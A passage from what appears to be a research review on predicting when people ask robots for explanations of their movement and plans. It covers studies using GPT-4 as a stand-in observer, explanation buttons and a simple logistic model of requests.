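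Both studies predict how people judge a robot's movement, and Liang and colleagues also link this judgment to how directly the robot travels. Neither study predicts when people will ask for an explanation. The warehouse data include ratings of surprise, which Wang and colleagues found to be related to wanting an explanation. Diehl and colleagues left these ratings out because a surprise can be good or bad. That makes sense for improving competence, but someone may want a pleasant surprise explained too. *STARS* (2026), which presents another method for predicting social impressions from movement, does use the surprise ratings. Even a good prediction of surprise would need testing against what people ask when asking takes time or effort.

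### Language models as stand-in observers

In 2024, Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether a robot could use a language model to predict how people would see its behaviour. They compared GPT-4's ratings with those of the people who had watched their 16 robot videos. For the statement that the robot should explain why it acted as it did, the correlation was 0.81, though with only 16 situations the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. GPT-4's ratings also correlated strongly with people's (0.83) on how desirable, intentional and surprising other behaviours were.

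A high correlation means that the model ranks situations much as people do, but a robot also needs to know at what rating to speak up. The models tended to give higher ratings than people, so a robot that spoke up whenever the rating reached 4 would probably interrupt too often. The human answers also recorded what people said they wanted, not what they actually requested.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, described 20 situations to GPT-4 and asked, for example, whether an observer would find the robot's plan explicable. On the plain descriptions, GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 online participants. The researchers then added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer, and GPT-4 got only one of the 20 situations right. When 20 people watched a blurred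 video of one situation, 15 correctly chose "can't say". The two results aren't directly comparable, because the people watched a video and GPT-4 read text.

Newer models have since replaced those in both tests, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. A more recent study, *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), had language models fill in standard questionnaires from the robot's side of a conversation and compared the answers with human ratings. It concludes that such self-assessment alone is probably not enough. The questionnaires covered impressions of a conversation, so the study does not show whether current models can judge plans or predict requests for explanations.

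### A button or a guess

The simplest alternative to prediction is to give people a button to ask for an explanation. Stange and Kopp (2023), in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, compare this with a robot that estimates what the user understands and offers an explanation when it detects a gap. They call the second approach "less reliable but also less disruptive". A spoken question has an advantage over both because its wording can show what the person doesn't understand.

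A button records only the requests people make, so it misses needs they don't express. In one of Stange and Kopp's studies, participants hesitated to ask a social robot for explanations even though the researchers had told them to ask. In another, 97 people watched six surprising robot behaviours, each followed by an explanation. The explanations made every behaviour easier to understand except the one that was already clearest. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviours seem more acceptable, but had no significant effect on how people judged the desirable ones. A robot might therefore do best to volunteer explanations for behaviour that is both surprising and unwelcome.

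Wang and colleagues also propose an algorithm that automatically detects surprising actions. It runs inside a belief-desire-intention robot, which chooses actions based on its beliefs and goals. The algorithm predicts surprise, which is more closely related to wanting an explanation than plan cost is, but it does not predict whether someone will ask for one.

The rescue-map results suggest using a button and a prediction together. Suppose a robot shows 100 of its best plans and 100 explicable ones to people who ask at the rates in the HRI report. If it only had a button, it would explain about 60 of its best plans and respond to 33 questions about explicable ones. If it only predicted requests by comparing maps, it would explain all 100 of its best plans but leave those 33 questions unanswered. A robot with both could explain plans that look suboptimal before anyone asks, and still answer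 people who doubt a plan that looks good. Those people would need more than an empty explanation. The robot could, for example, confirm that no better route exists on their map and say whether its own map shows one.

### Predicting the request itself

To predict requests, researchers would have to train a model on requests. The simplest version would give each person $i$ a general readiness to ask, $a_i$, and add an effect $b$ for plans that look suboptimal on her map:

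$$\ln\frac{P(\text{ask})}{1 - P(\text{ask})} = a_i + b\,x$$

Here $x$ is 1 for a plan that looks suboptimal and 0 for one that looks optimal. In the reconstructed rescue-map counts, the odds of a request were 32 to 9 when the plan looked suboptimal and 4 to 9 when it looked optimal. The first odds are eight times the second, so $b$ is about 2.1, ignoring differences between people. Researchers could add terms for surprise, the difficulty of checking the route and the burden of asking, and test whether each improves predictions for new people.

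The training data would have to include plans that the robot did not explain in advance, because a person has no reason to request an explanation they have already been given. A robot that always chose explicable plans would also learn nothing about how a person responds to inexplicable ones.

Minimising requests for explanation would be a poor goal for a planner, even if it could predict them accurately. Sukkerd and colleagues found that people often accept routes that are not the best for them, so a planner designed only to avoid questions could succeed by choosing routes whose faults people overlook. Its designers would also have to measure whether people judged the plans correctly, including the plans nobody asked about.
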